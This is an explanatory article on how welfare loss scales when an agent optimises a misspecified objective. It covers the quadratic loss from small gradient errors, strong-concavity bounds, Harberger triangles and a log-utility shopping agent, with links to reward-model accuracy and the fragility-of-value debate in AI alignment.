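# How much welfare is lost when an objective is slightly wrong: concave utility and the cost of misspecification

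## What does it mean for an objective to be slightly wrong?

Misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an agent maximises and the value it should capture. It arises when someone replaces a complicated aim with something easier to write down or measure. For example, schools measure education by test scores, and governments measure welfare by GDP. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* treats both as cases of the same problem, maximising a proxy, and adds AI systems, which developers train on a simplified stand-in for what people want.

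Researchers disagree about how much such a mismatch reduces welfare. One view is that human value is fragile, meaning that if a powerful agent optimises the world for a slightly altered description of human value, the result is worth little by the accurate description. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of "fragile" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced it in 2009. Elementary calculus suggests a much smaller loss, because a small step away from the maximum of a smooth function lowers its value only in proportion to the square of the step. Both positions depend on the word "slightly", which has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure the error.

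### Choosing by the wrong function

An agent picks one outcome from a feasible set, meaning the outcomes that its money, its time or the laws of nature allow. The true utility, U, is the function that gives how good each outcome really is for the people concerned. The agent does not have U. It has V, the specified objective (also called the proxy), and it picks the outcome where V is highest. Write x∗ for the feasible outcome with the highest U, and x̂ for the agent's choice. The welfare loss is then

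U(x∗) − U(x̂).

The running example is an agent that shops for a household. It must decide how to divide a fixed budget among several goods with fixed prices. For simplicity, the household counts as one person with consistent preferences. It always wants more of every good, so the agent spends the whole budget, but it values each further unit of a good a little less than the one before. The agent has only imperfect estimates of how much each good matters to the household.

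With two goods, say food and fuel, every possible division of the money is a point on a line from all fuel to all food. U and V can each be drawn as a hump-shaped curve above that line. U peaks where food takes 60% of the money. The agent overrates food a little, so V peaks at 70%, and the agent spends 70% on food. The loss is the height of U at 60% minus its height at 70%. It can never be negative, whatever V looks like, because U is never higher than at its peak. If V also peaks at 60%, the loss is zero, even if V is wrong almost everywhere.

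*Second Order Risk* (2009) contains nearly the same picture for an investor who picks a portfolio with a faulty model. There, the model's curve also peaks higher than the true one, so the investor expects more than even perfect information could deliver. The shortfall from the forecast is therefore a poor measure of the welfare loss, because an investor can fall far short of an inflated forecast while holding nearly the best portfolio available.

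The status quo is also a poor guide to welfare loss. Neth calls the welfare loss just defined "ideal proxy loss" and distinguishes it from "actual proxy loss", which is the utility at the starting point minus the utility at the agent's choice. In his example, true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and limited resources constrain how much of both can exist together. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers utility by 1.75 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it by 0.25 if the world started with 2 of each. The welfare loss is about 2.4 in both cases, because it compares the agent's choice with the best feasible state.

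If V has several equally high peaks, Neth suggests taking the one where U is lowest.

### Curvature, peaks and corners

The marginal value of a good is the utility added by one more unit of it or, in calculus terms, the slope of U with respect to that good. Curvature is how quickly that slope changes, and most of what follows depends on it.

A function is concave when a mixture of two outcomes is always worth at least the same mixture of their utilities. For example, half of one basket plus half of another is worth at least the average of the two baskets' utilities. Straight lines meet this definition. A function is strictly concave when a mixture of two different outcomes is always worth strictly more than the same mixture of their utilities, so marginal value falls as the quantity grows. If the feasible set also contains every mixture of its members, a strictly concave U has at most one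 best outcome.

A strongly concave function curves downward by at least some minimum amount everywhere. For a function of one variable, this means that the second derivative is −μ or lower at every point, for some fixed positive number μ. The function −x² qualifies because its second derivative is always −2. The function −x⁴ is strictly concave but not strongly concave, because its second derivative, −12x², reaches zero at the peak. Missing the peak by 0.1 therefore loses 0.01 under −x² but only 0.0001 under −x⁴.

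A peak can be an interior solution or a corner solution. At an interior solution, no limit binds and the slope of U is zero in every direction the agent could move. In the shopping example, the household buys some of both goods, and the last pound spent on food adds exactly as much to U as the last pound spent on fuel. (The budget always binds, but the household is only choosing how to divide it, so that limit is already accounted for.) At a corner solution, a limit such as "no less than zero" stops the agent, and U may still be rising in the direction of that limit. Neth's happiness-maximiser stops at a corner because it has no beauty left to give up, though it would give up more if it could.

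### A unit for the loss

A welfare loss of 0.25 means nothing by itself, because utility has no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok has 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, and each number on the second is four times the number on the first, plus one. Sending this person to Bangkok when Cardiff was available loses 0.25 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

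The lottery gives meaning to the size of the gaps in utility between options, and curvature depends on those gaps. If a utility function recorded only the order of the options, any change to its values that kept the order would serve equally well, and such a change can turn a concave curve into a straight line.

Errors in V have the same problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) studies how to measure the distance between reward functions, the objectives of agents that learn by trial and error. It notes that multiplying an objective by a large constant moves it numerically far from the original without changing how it ranks anything. If an objective is instead multiplied by a tiny constant and by minus that constant, the two results are almost equal numerically but rank everything in opposite orders. So V and U have to be on a common scale before they can be compared. In one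 of their models, Cross and colleagues rescale each function to run from 0 to 1.

For the loss, a common remedy is to divide by the range of U, the gap between the best and worst feasible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues do this, as does Gancarova (2011) in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*. In her simplest case, both objectives are linear, the feasible set is a ball of radius 1, and the objectives' directions differ by an angle α. The loss is 1 − cos α and the range is 2, so for an angle of 10 degrees the loss is about 0.8% of the range.

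Dividing by the range works badly for the household. If it cannot do without food, its utility may fall without limit as the food runs out. The range is then infinite, so every ordinary loss is zero as a fraction of it. A better unit for problems with a budget is the budget-equivalent loss, the fraction of the budget whose removal would reduce welfare as much as the misspecification does. If the agent's basket leaves the household exactly as well off as a perfect shopper would with 98% of the money, the budget-equivalent loss is 2%. Rescaling or shifting U doesn't change this figure, because the two situations being compared remain equally good. But the unit requires a single resource that could run short, and 2% of the budget matters more to a household near subsistence than to a comfortable one.

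### Five ways to size an error

The uniform error, δ, is the largest difference between V and U at any feasible outcome, so a single badly misjudged outcome is enough to make it large. The welfare loss is at most 2δ, without any assumption about curvature, because at worst V underrates the best outcome by δ and overrates the agent's choice by δ. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a finer version that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. A large overestimate of any outcome can do damage, because maximising V favours outcomes that V overrates. Underestimates are harmless as long as V still gives roughly the right score to at least one good option.

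The gradient error, ε, is the largest difference between the marginal values that V and U assign, over the feasible outcomes. A maximiser trades one good against another by their marginal values, so this measure is the most closely related to what it chooses. If the feasible set is bounded and any two outcomes in it are joined by a fairly direct path within it, a small gradient error also keeps the uniform error small, once we add a constant to V so that it equals U at some point. A small uniform error does not guarantee a small gradient error, because two functions can stay close in value while one of them oscillates steeply.

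Often the error is most naturally described as wrong weights on different goods. The shopping agent might overweight food by 20%. Neth mentions someone who knows that two features matter, but not how much each one matters, and simply adds them up. Cross and colleagues call an objective a "tradeoff proxy" if it counts everything people care about but may trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. For example, a restaurant's purchasing agent might count both the number of meals and customer satisfaction but give too much weight to the number of meals. Only relative weights affect the choice, so an agent that overrates every good by half buys the same basket as one with perfect estimates.

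Displacement is the distance between x̂ and x∗, which in the two-good picture is ten percentage points of the budget. *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification* (2026) bounds the welfare loss above and below by multiples of the squared displacement when the curvature of U stays between fixed limits. Displacement is hard to use in practice because computing it requires knowing the true optimum, and someone who knew that would have little need of V.

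The remaining measure, which machine learning relies on heavily, is the share of sampled cases in which V and U disagree. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a program that has learned from human judgements to score answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Because accuracy depends only on order, it needs no common scale, but it also doesn't measure how bad a wrong ranking is. Cross and colleagues count disagreements in the scores themselves. In one model they count any difference, and in another only differences larger than a set tolerance.

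Every such share depends on where the sample came from, and an agent that optimises hard may end up in places the sample hardly covered. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the system it produces the "proxy gap". The gap can be small. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict results when a chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. When the reward model was used in training, the outcome also depended on whether it and the chatbot came from the same model family. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training so slow, by giving nearly equal scores to the likely answers, that a less accurate one does better. The welfare loss defined here does not cover that case, because it assumes that the agent has already reached the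 maximum of V.

### One objective, several verdicts

A small calculation shows that these measures can rank the same objectives differently. Let outcomes x be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let U(x) = 1 − 4(x − ½)², which rises from 0 at the edges to 1 in the middle. Three misspecified versions each add an error to U. The tilted version adds 0.2(x − ½), a gentle slope. The rippled version adds 0.001 sin(1000x), a very fine, shallow wave. The spiked version adds a spike that has height 1.1 at x = 0 and falls linearly to 0 at x = 0.01.

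| | Tilt | Ripple | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| Gradient error | 0.2 | 1 | 110 |
| Share of outcomes off by more than 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Displacement | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Welfare loss | 0.0025 | 0.00002 | 1 |

By gradient error the ripple is five times worse than the tilt, although it does far less harm. By the share of outcomes noticeably off, the tilt is much the worst of the three, and it costs a quarter of one per cent of the range. The spike is off in one outcome out of a hundred and costs everything, since the agent goes straight to the needle, where U is at its lowest. Without the tolerance, counting any difference at all as a disagreement, the spike would even come out as the most accurate of the three. (Errors in weights do not appear in the table because this U has no separate goods to weigh.)

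Displacement ranks the three objectives correctly here, but only because they share one symmetrical U. It can also mislead when the true utilities differ. In the earlier example, a miss of 0.1 reduced utility a hundred times more under −x² than under −x⁴.

To test how much the choice of measure matters, Skalse and colleagues generated small random decision problems with 32 states and 4 actions. They drew 49,152 pairs of reward functions and checked how well 223 measures tracked the loss from optimising one member of a pair in place of the other. An earlier distance called EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss. Skalse and colleagues' own measure, which first removes differences that cannot affect how the objective ranks courses of action, reached 0.856. Changing only how EPIC scales the functions and adds up the differences cut its correlation to 0.052. These random problems lack the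 smooth curvature of the shopping example, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another distance, with its own bound on the loss.

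## Why does a small error cost only its square?

A thermostat is the simplest case. Suppose the household is most comfortable at 20 degrees and true utility falls away on both sides as a parabola,

U(x) = −½k(x − 20)²,

where k is the curvature. A thermostat that is e degrees off loses ½ke². With k = 2, one degree off costs 1, two degrees cost 4, and half a degree costs a quarter.

The loss grows with the square of the error because the slope of U is zero at 20 degrees and steepens in proportion to the distance from there. The first small step away therefore lowers U by almost nothing. At a distance of e degrees, the slope has size ke. Adding up the slope along the way gives the total loss, which is the area of a triangle with base e and height ke, or ½ke².

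This calculation takes the displacement e as given. An agent with a wrong V arrives at its displacement through its errors about marginal value. Say it overrates warmth, so that V(x) = U(x) + εx and every extra degree counts for ε too much. V peaks where its slope, −k(x − 20) + ε, is zero, which is ε/k degrees too warm. The loss is then

½k(ε/k)² = ε²/(2k).

The tilted objective in the earlier table follows this formula. Its U has a curvature of 8, and the tilt adds 0.2 to every marginal value. The peak therefore moves by 0.2/8 = 0.025, and the welfare loss is 0.2²/16 = 0.0025.

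A smooth utility function with some curvature at its peak is close to a parabola near that peak, though few true utilities are exact parabolas. Suppose the household's utility is 0.6 ln(food) + 0.4 ln(fuel), which peaks when food takes 60% of the budget. If the agent spends 65% on food, the parabola that fits this peak gives a loss of 0.0052, and the true loss is 0.0054. At 70%, the parabola gives 0.021 and the true loss is 0.023. The approximation is poor at 90%, where the parabola gives 0.19 and the true loss is 0.31.

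### Many goods at once

With many goods, the slope becomes a gradient, which lists each good's marginal value. Let V = U + εh, where h is a smooth function that gives the shape of the error and ε sets its size. Let g be the gradient of h at x∗, and let H be the Hessian of U at x∗, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction. Assume that x∗ is an interior solution and that U curves downward in every direction there. The derivation below uses a small displacement d.

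1. Near the optimum, U(x∗ + d) ≈ U(x∗) + ½dᵀHd. There is no term proportional to d, because the gradient of U is zero at an interior optimum.
2. The agent stops where the gradient of V is zero. Near x∗ this means Hd + εg ≈ 0, so d ≈ ε(−H)⁻¹g.
3. Putting this d into the loss, ½dᵀ(−H)d, gives

loss ≈ ½ε²·gᵀ(−H)⁻¹g.

The curvature of h does not appear, because it changes d only by an amount of order ε². *Bayesian Confidence Recalibration and Research-Equilibrium Criticality* (2026) proves a related result for smooth, strongly concave decision problems, where someone chooses an action under one parameter value and judges it under another. That proof also depends on the absence of a linear term, as in step 1.

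Spokoiny (2025) shows in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization* that the formula for d is exact when the original function is quadratic and the error is linear. In that case, V gains exactly as much as U loses when the agent moves from x∗ to x̂. For other smooth functions, he bounds the discrepancy in d by a multiple of the squared error. One of his examples, with its sign reversed for maximisation, is U(x) = −½x² + τx³/6. If V(x) = U(x) + εx and τε = 3/8, the curvature halves between x∗ and x̂, so the peak moves a third further than the formula predicts and the loss is 0.74ε² instead of 0.5ε².

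A more serious limitation is that the approximation holds for "small enough" ε, with no indication of how small that is. With the spiked objective in the earlier table, the agent loses everything when the spike is at full height. If the spike is a tenth lower, V is 0.99 at the edge and 1 in the middle, so the agent stays in the middle and loses nothing. The derivatives at x∗ can't be used to predict this jump.

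### A bound for errors of any size

A stronger assumption about U removes the words "small enough". Let the feasible set be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Let U have curvature of at least μ throughout the set, so that for any two feasible points x and y,

U(y) ≤ U(x) + ∇U(x)·(y − x) − ½μ|y − x|².

Here ∇U(x) is the gradient at x, and its product with y − x is the change in U that the slope at x predicts. The inequality means that U falls short of this prediction by at least a parabola. Finally, let V have a gradient that differs from that of U by a vector of length ε or less at every feasible point. Then

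U(x∗) − U(x̂) ≤ ε²/(2μ) and |x̂ − x∗| ≤ ε/μ.

The proof is short. Write D for the distance between x̂ and x∗.

1. V cannot slope upward from x̂ towards x∗, so ∇V(x̂)·(x∗ − x̂) ≤ 0. If it did, a short step towards x∗ would raise V, and convexity of the feasible set makes that step available. V needs a gradient here, but it does not need to be concave.
2. U can slope upward in that direction, but only gently: ∇U(x̂)·(x∗ − x̂) ≤ εD. This line uses the limit on the gradient error, and only at the point x̂.
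3. Setting x = x̂ and y = x∗ in the curvature inequality gives U(x∗) − U(x̂) ≤ εD − ½μD². This line uses the curvature of U.
4. The right-hand side is a parabola in D. It peaks at D = ε/μ, where its height is ε²/(2μ), so the loss cannot exceed that figure whatever D is. This line is only algebra.
5. For the displacement, start from x∗ instead. U cannot slope upward from its own best feasible point towards x̂, so the curvature inequality makes the loss at least ½μD². Together with line 3 this gives ½μD² ≤ εD − ½μD², and therefore D ≤ ε/μ.

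Both results are standard in the mathematics of optimisation, usually stated for a point where the gradient is small. If x̂ is an interior solution, the gradient of V is zero there, so the gradient of U has length at most ε. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves both bounds for unconstrained problems, and *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves the bound on value for any convex set. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, uses the same relation to show how fast gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill, approaches a minimum. A lemma in *Adaptive Accelerated Gradient Converging Methods under Holderian Error Bound Condition* (2016) bounds the displacement by 2ε/μ, twice the figure above, because its proof omits the term −½μD² in line 3.

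The rippled objective from the earlier table shows that V can be far from concave. Its second derivative ranges from about −1,008 to +992, and it has about 40 small peaks, all in the middle quarter of the range, where the slope of U is gentle enough for the ripple to cancel it. Its gradient error is 1 and U has a curvature of 8, so the bound limits the loss to 1/16, or about 0.06. The actual loss is 0.00002. The bound holds but is very loose here, because it allows for an error that pushes steadily in one direction, and the ripple keeps changing direction.

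The curvature can also come from V. *Decision-Weighted Flow Matching for Contextual Stochastic Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to support decisions under uncertainty, requires the learned objective to be curved. A variant of the proof above covers this case. If V has curvature of at least μ, then V is at least ½μD² lower at x∗ than at x̂. The difference between U and V can change by at most εD between the two points. So the loss in U is again at most εD − ½μD², and hence at most ε²/(2μ), even if U is not concave. This version could be more practical, since a designer can inspect V but not U. However, it needs the gradient error to stay small all the way from x̂ to x∗, which a designer can't check from V alone.

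An upper limit on curvature gives a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the curvature of U never exceeds L and both optima are interior. Let ε₀ be the gradient error at x̂, which is also the length of U's gradient there. That gradient must shrink to zero at x∗ and can change by at most L per unit of distance, so the two optima are at least ε₀/L apart. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) derives from this a loss of at least με₀²/(2L²). The bound improves to ε₀²/(2L) if the agent could take a step of length ε₀/L from x̂ in the direction in which U rises fastest, because that step would raise U by at least that amount. When the curvature is the same everywhere and in every direction, μ equals L and the loss is exactly ε₀²/(2μ).

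### The envelope theorem

Economists call the general principle the envelope theorem. When a parameter of a maximisation problem changes slightly, the best attainable value changes only through the parameter's direct effect. The chooser's response has no first-order effect on that value, because the original choice was already optimal.

When the price of fuel rises by a penny, a household that keeps buying the same basket pays an extra penny for each unit of fuel. It can save something by changing the basket, but the saving is proportional to the square of the price change. Hines (1999) relates in *Three Sides of Harberger Triangles* that the economist Stanley Jevons recognized part of this in 1871. Jevons observed that a very small price rise lowers utility by the price change times the quantity bought times the marginal utility of income. That loss does not depend on how the household responds.

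Misspecification is a special case with no direct effect, because changing V does not change U. Welfare can change only through the agent's choice, and by the theorem this effect is zero to first order. As ε grows from zero, x̂ starts moving at the rate (−H)⁻¹g, but the initial rate of change of U(x̂) is zero. The same reasoning underlies economic models of near-rational behaviour, in which people lose very little from small mistakes.

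### The deadweight-loss triangle

The square law appeared in the economics of taxation long before research on AI objectives. There it describes deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax stops worthwhile trades. Suppose buyers value the next unit of a good at 10 − q when they already have q units, and producing it costs q. Trade ideally continues to 5 units, where value equals cost. A tax of 1 per unit stops it at 4.5, where value exceeds cost by exactly the tax. Over the lost half unit, the gain per unit would have fallen steadily from 1 to 0, so the total loss is a triangle with area ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25. The tax revenue doesn't count as a loss, since someone else receives it. Doubling the tax to 2 stops trade at 4 units and raises the loss to 1, four times as much.

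In the notation used above, U is the total gain from trade, 10q − q², with curvature 2. Buyers and sellers together behave like an agent that maximises V = U − tq, where t is the tax. The gradient error is t, so the loss is t²/(2 × 2), which gives the same losses of 0.25 and 1 for taxes of 1 and 2.

According to Hines, the French engineer Jules Dupuit saw in 1844 that the area generally depends on the square of the tax rate. But economists rarely estimated such losses until Arnold Harberger showed in the 1950s and 1960s how to do it with a few assumptions. The triangles are now named after him. *The Measurement of Social Welfare* applies the same kind of approximation to a whole economy to estimate the gap in social welfare between the best allocation of resources and the actual one.

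Hines also notes that existing market failures can turn the triangles into larger trapezoids. In the example, adding a tax of 1 to an untaxed market reduces welfare by 0.25. Adding it to a market that already has a tax of 2 raises the loss from 1 to 2.25, an increase of 1.25. The loss from a small error is second-order only when the agent starts at the optimum, and once the agent is away from it, a further error in the same direction causes a first-order loss.

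*Efficiency Costs of Incomplete Markets*, a working paper by Baqaee and Burstein (2025), uses the approximation to estimate how much is lost because households cannot fully insure themselves against swings in income. It measures the budget-equivalent loss for a whole society as the share of total consumption that would be left over if insurance were perfect and each household were compensated to stay exactly as well off as before. The paper treats each household's missing insurance as an implicit tax. This tax is the height of a triangle whose base is the gap between the household's share of total consumption at a given time and its average share.

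In Baqaee and Burstein's main calibration, a household whose share is 10% below both its starting level and its average faces an implicit tax of about 20%. The triangle is ½ × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1% of its consumption. Summed over all households and dates, the triangles come to about 20% of total consumption. Even at a loss that large, the approximate and exact results look the same on their graph. This is encouraging for the quadratic formula, but the model may make it look more accurate than it usually is. With their type of utility function, if the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, the logarithm of the loss ratio is exactly proportional to the variance, however large the swings are. Income in the model has that distribution, so consumption may come close to it.

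### Steep directions and flat ones

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same expansion to the question of whether human value is fragile. He did so in an online exchange with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, about an essay in which Katja Grace had doubted that it is fragile. Turner held that fragility measures how much worse outcomes become when something perturbs the goals that steer them. Wentworth asked when a state of the world that maximises a perturbed utility function is also nearly the best by the original one.

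Wentworth's toy model expands U to second order around the best state of the world and looks at the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Each eigenvalue has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and its size is the curvature of U along that direction. A displacement dᵢ along a direction with curvature λᵢ lowers U by ½λᵢdᵢ², and the losses from the separate directions add up. If constraints allow the world to move only along directions in which U is nearly flat, every reachable state near the best one is almost as good. Value is fragile if the world can move along directions in which U curves sharply, because an error in V may shift the optimum that way. Wentworth said that the model had a long list of problems. An obvious one is that it describes only the neighbourhood of the best state, and a badly wrong V could send the agent far outside it.

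It would be easy to conclude from this model that an objective needs to be most accurate about the steep directions. That is right for one kind of error and wrong for another. Take

U = −½(100a² + b²),

which has its optimum at a = b = 0, a curvature of 100 along a and a curvature of 1 along b.

| | Along a (steep) | Along b (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the optimum moves by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
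| Movement if the marginal value is off by 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Loss from that movement | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

A given displacement causes a hundred times more loss in the steep direction than in the flat one, but a given gradient error causes a hundred times less. This is because a wrong marginal value barely shifts the optimum where curvature is strong, but shifts it a hundred times farther in the flat direction. Loss grows with the square of that distance, which outweighs the weaker curvature. If a gradient error of size 0.1 points equally along both directions, the total loss is about 0.0025, and 99% of it comes from the flat direction, b.

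The row that applies depends on how the mistake arises. A thermostat whose sensor reads half a degree low makes the house half a degree too warm, regardless of how much the household minds. The displacement is fixed, so the loss grows with the curvature. An agent that overrates warmth by a fixed amount per degree does more harm in a household that hardly minds the temperature, because it turns the heating up further. The two formulas give the same loss when they describe the same error. For example, a sensor error that shifts the optimum by 0.1 along a corresponds to a gradient error of 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the loss is again 10²/(2 × 100) = 0.5.

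Whether a direction is steep or flat also depends on the units. Measuring a in units a tenth as large turns U into −½(a² + b²), which curves equally in both directions. A gradient error of 0.1 per old unit of a becomes 0.01 per new unit, and the loss is still 0.00005. The expression gᵀ(−H)⁻¹g always stays the same under such a change of units, but ε and μ can change. In the old units, μ is 1 because of the flat direction, so the general bound for this error is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, a hundred times the true loss. In the new units the bound is 0.01²/2, which equals the true loss.

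## How precise does a specification have to be?

The bound ε²/(2μ) does not directly show how precise a specification has to be, because ε and μ both depend on the units used to measure the goods. The shopping example avoids this problem if the household's utility has a common textbook form. The loss then depends only on the proportions by which the agent misjudges the goods, and it converts exactly into a fraction of the budget.

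The example comes from SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that try to meet a set aspiration instead of maximising an objective. Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, collects the project's posts, and he and Simon Dima wrote the one about shopping. In their model, utility is logarithmic:

U = Σ cⱼ ln xⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the amount of good j, the weight cⱼ is how much the household values it, and C is the sum of the weights. Prices and the size of the budget only add a constant to U, so the agent only has to choose how to split the budget. An extra pound spent on good j adds utility in proportion to cⱼ/pⱼ, where pⱼ is good j's share of the budget. At the best split this ratio is the same for every good, so each good's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight, pⱼ = cⱼ/C.

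The agent has only estimates of the weights, ĉⱼ, with sum Ĉ. It follows the same rule and spends the share qⱼ = ĉⱼ/Ĉ on good j. The welfare loss is therefore

U(x∗) − U(x̂) = C · Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true shares p from the estimated shares q, written KL(p‖q). It measures how far apart the two sets of shares are and is zero only when they are identical. It is otherwise positive, and swapping p and q can change its value. Spending too little on an important good can therefore lose more welfare than spending too much on a minor one. For example, an agent that splits its money 90 to 10 between two equally important goods loses 0.51C, while an agent that splits its money equally when the right split is 90 to 10 loses 0.37C.

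To see that the loss is quadratic for small errors, let eⱼ = ln(ĉⱼ/cⱼ) be the error in the logarithm of each weight. Doubling a weight gives an error of 0.69, and halving it gives −0.69. Substituting the agent's shares into the divergence gives an exact formula,

KL(p‖q) = ln(Σ pⱼ exp(eⱼ)) − Σ pⱼeⱼ.

If the errors are small, exp(eⱼ) is close to 1 + eⱼ + ½eⱼ². The terms proportional to the errors then cancel, which leaves

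KL(p‖q) ≈ ½Var(e).

The variance counts each good in proportion to its share of the budget: Var(e) = Σ pⱼeⱼ² − (Σ pⱼeⱼ)².

Cutting the budget by a fraction b multiplies every amount by 1 − b, which lowers welfare by −C ln(1 − b). Setting this equal to the welfare loss from misspecification gives the budget-equivalent loss, b = 1 − exp(−KL(p‖q)), which doesn't depend on the total weight C.

For two equally valuable goods, the table shows what happens when the agent overrates one relative to the other.

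| Ratio misjudged by a factor of | Agent's spending | Budget-equivalent loss | ½Var(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% and 48% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 67% and 33% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 91% and 9% | 42.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% and 0.1% | 94% | 596% |

Misjudging the ratio by 10% costs the household about a thousandth of its budget. The agent has to misjudge it by a factor of about 14 before it wastes half the money. At a factor of 1,000, a household with £1,000 is as badly off as one that spends £63 perfectly. If the agent estimates a good's weight as exactly zero, it buys none of that good and the loss in utility has no limit. The quadratic approximation is good up to a factor of about 2 but useless at 1,000, where it gives a loss of almost six times the budget.

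### Other degrees of curvature

Logarithmic utility belongs to a family in which the marginal value of good j is cⱼxⱼ^(−γ), with all goods measured in pounds' worth. The curvature parameter, γ, sets how quickly marginal value falls. Doubling the amount of a good halves its marginal value when γ is 1, quarters it when γ is 2, and leaves it unchanged when γ is 0, which is the case of linear utility. For any positive γ, the budget-equivalent loss has a simple approximation:

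b ≈ Var(e)/(2γ).

The derivation for γ other than 1 takes four steps.

1. At the best split, marginal values are equal. The best budget share sⱼ is therefore proportional to cⱼ^(1/γ).
2. The agent equalises its estimated marginal values, so its share ŝⱼ is proportional to sⱼ exp(eⱼ/γ).
3. The utility of the agent's basket is Σ sⱼ(ŝⱼ/sⱼ)^(1−γ) times that of the best basket. Scaling the best basket down to a fraction 1 − b multiplies its utility by (1 − b)^(1−γ). Equating the two gives 1 − b = [Σ sⱼ(ŝⱼ/sⱼ)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)).
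4. Expanding this to second order in the errors gives b ≈ Var(e)/(2γ), where the variance weights each good by its best budget share, sⱼ.

Higher curvature makes a given spending error more harmful but also makes the agent misspend less, as with the steep and flat directions in the earlier example. A proportional error in spending causes a welfare loss proportional to γ and to the square of the error. An error of e in the weights shifts spending by only e/γ, so for a given e the loss is proportional to γ × (1/γ)² = 1/γ.

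Solving the rule for the error shows that, to keep the loss at or below b, the standard deviation of the errors in the log weights can be at most √(2γb). The next table converts this limit into a percentage error in the weights.

| γ | Typical error allowed for a 1% loss | Typical error allowed for a 0.01% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.0% |
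| 4 | 33% | 2.9% |

Reducing the loss a hundredfold requires weights only about ten times as precise. If the loss were first-order, they would have to be a hundred times as precise.

The rule assumes that the errors are small compared with γ, because e/γ determines how far spending moves. Suppose again that two goods are equally valuable, and the agent misjudges their relative value by a factor of 2. When γ is 2, the rule gives a loss of 3.0%, and the true loss is 2.9%. When γ is 0.5, the rule gives 12% and the true loss is 10%. When γ is 0.1, the rule gives 60%, but the true loss is only about 7%. The agent then spends 99.9% of the money on one good, but this does little harm because the goods are equally valuable and the household has little taste for variety.

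### Many goods

People value many things, so it would be natural to expect that an objective covering a thousand goods needs much more accurate weights than one covering ten. In this model it does not. Suppose the errors are independent, each with standard deviation σ. The expected loss is then approximately

b ≈ σ²(1 − Σ sⱼ²)/(2γ).

When k goods have equal shares of the budget, the expression in brackets is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two goods, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. Past the first few goods, adding more barely changes the loss, because there are more errors but each affects a smaller share of the budget. When a few goods take most of the budget, the expression is close to what it would be if only those few existed.

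Correlation between the errors can reduce the expected loss but cannot raise it above σ²/(2γ), because a variance can never exceed the average squared error. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, this multiplies the expected loss by 1 − ρ. If the agent overrates every good by the same factor, the variance is zero and so is the loss.

Correlated errors can make the loss much less predictable, though. With a thousand independent errors, the actual loss is almost always close to its average. Suppose instead that the goods fall into two groups, each with half the budget, and the agent makes one shared error about each group. For example, the household's agent might misjudge comfort as a whole against health as a whole. The expected loss is σ²/(4γ), half of what a thousand independent errors would cause. But if the two shared errors are normally distributed, the loss has about a 16% chance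 of exceeding σ²/(2γ). A designer who checked only a few goods in one group would also learn nothing about the imbalance between the groups.

Heitzig and Dima reached a similar result for log-normal weights, meaning weights whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. They let η be the standard deviation of the true log weights and σ that of the agent's errors, all independent. Their approximation for the average welfare loss is

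k · (σ²/2) · exp(η²/2).

This loss grows with the number of goods only because the total weight C does, with an average of k exp(η²/2). Dividing the loss by that average leaves σ²/2, which is exactly what the rule gives for many goods when γ is 1.

Their derivation treats C and Ĉ as close to their averages. They expected it to work best with many goods and small values of σ and η, and judged by eye that simulations agreed. When errors are large, the approximation needs a great many goods. If the true weights are equal, the variance of Ĉ relative to its squared average is (exp(σ²) − 1)/k, which is about 1.7/k for σ = 1 and 8,100/k for σ = 3. With σ = 3 and only a hundred goods, a few greatly overrated ones dominate the sum, and the approximation overstates the loss. Because the logarithm is concave, the approximation is an upper limit on the average loss for any number of goods.

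### When is it better to stop optimising?

An agent that maximises V can fall well short of the best basket and still do better than if it had pursued V less fully. Heitzig and Dima ran a simulation to find out when this stops being true and a Goodhart effect appears, in which true value falls as the proxy is pushed further up.

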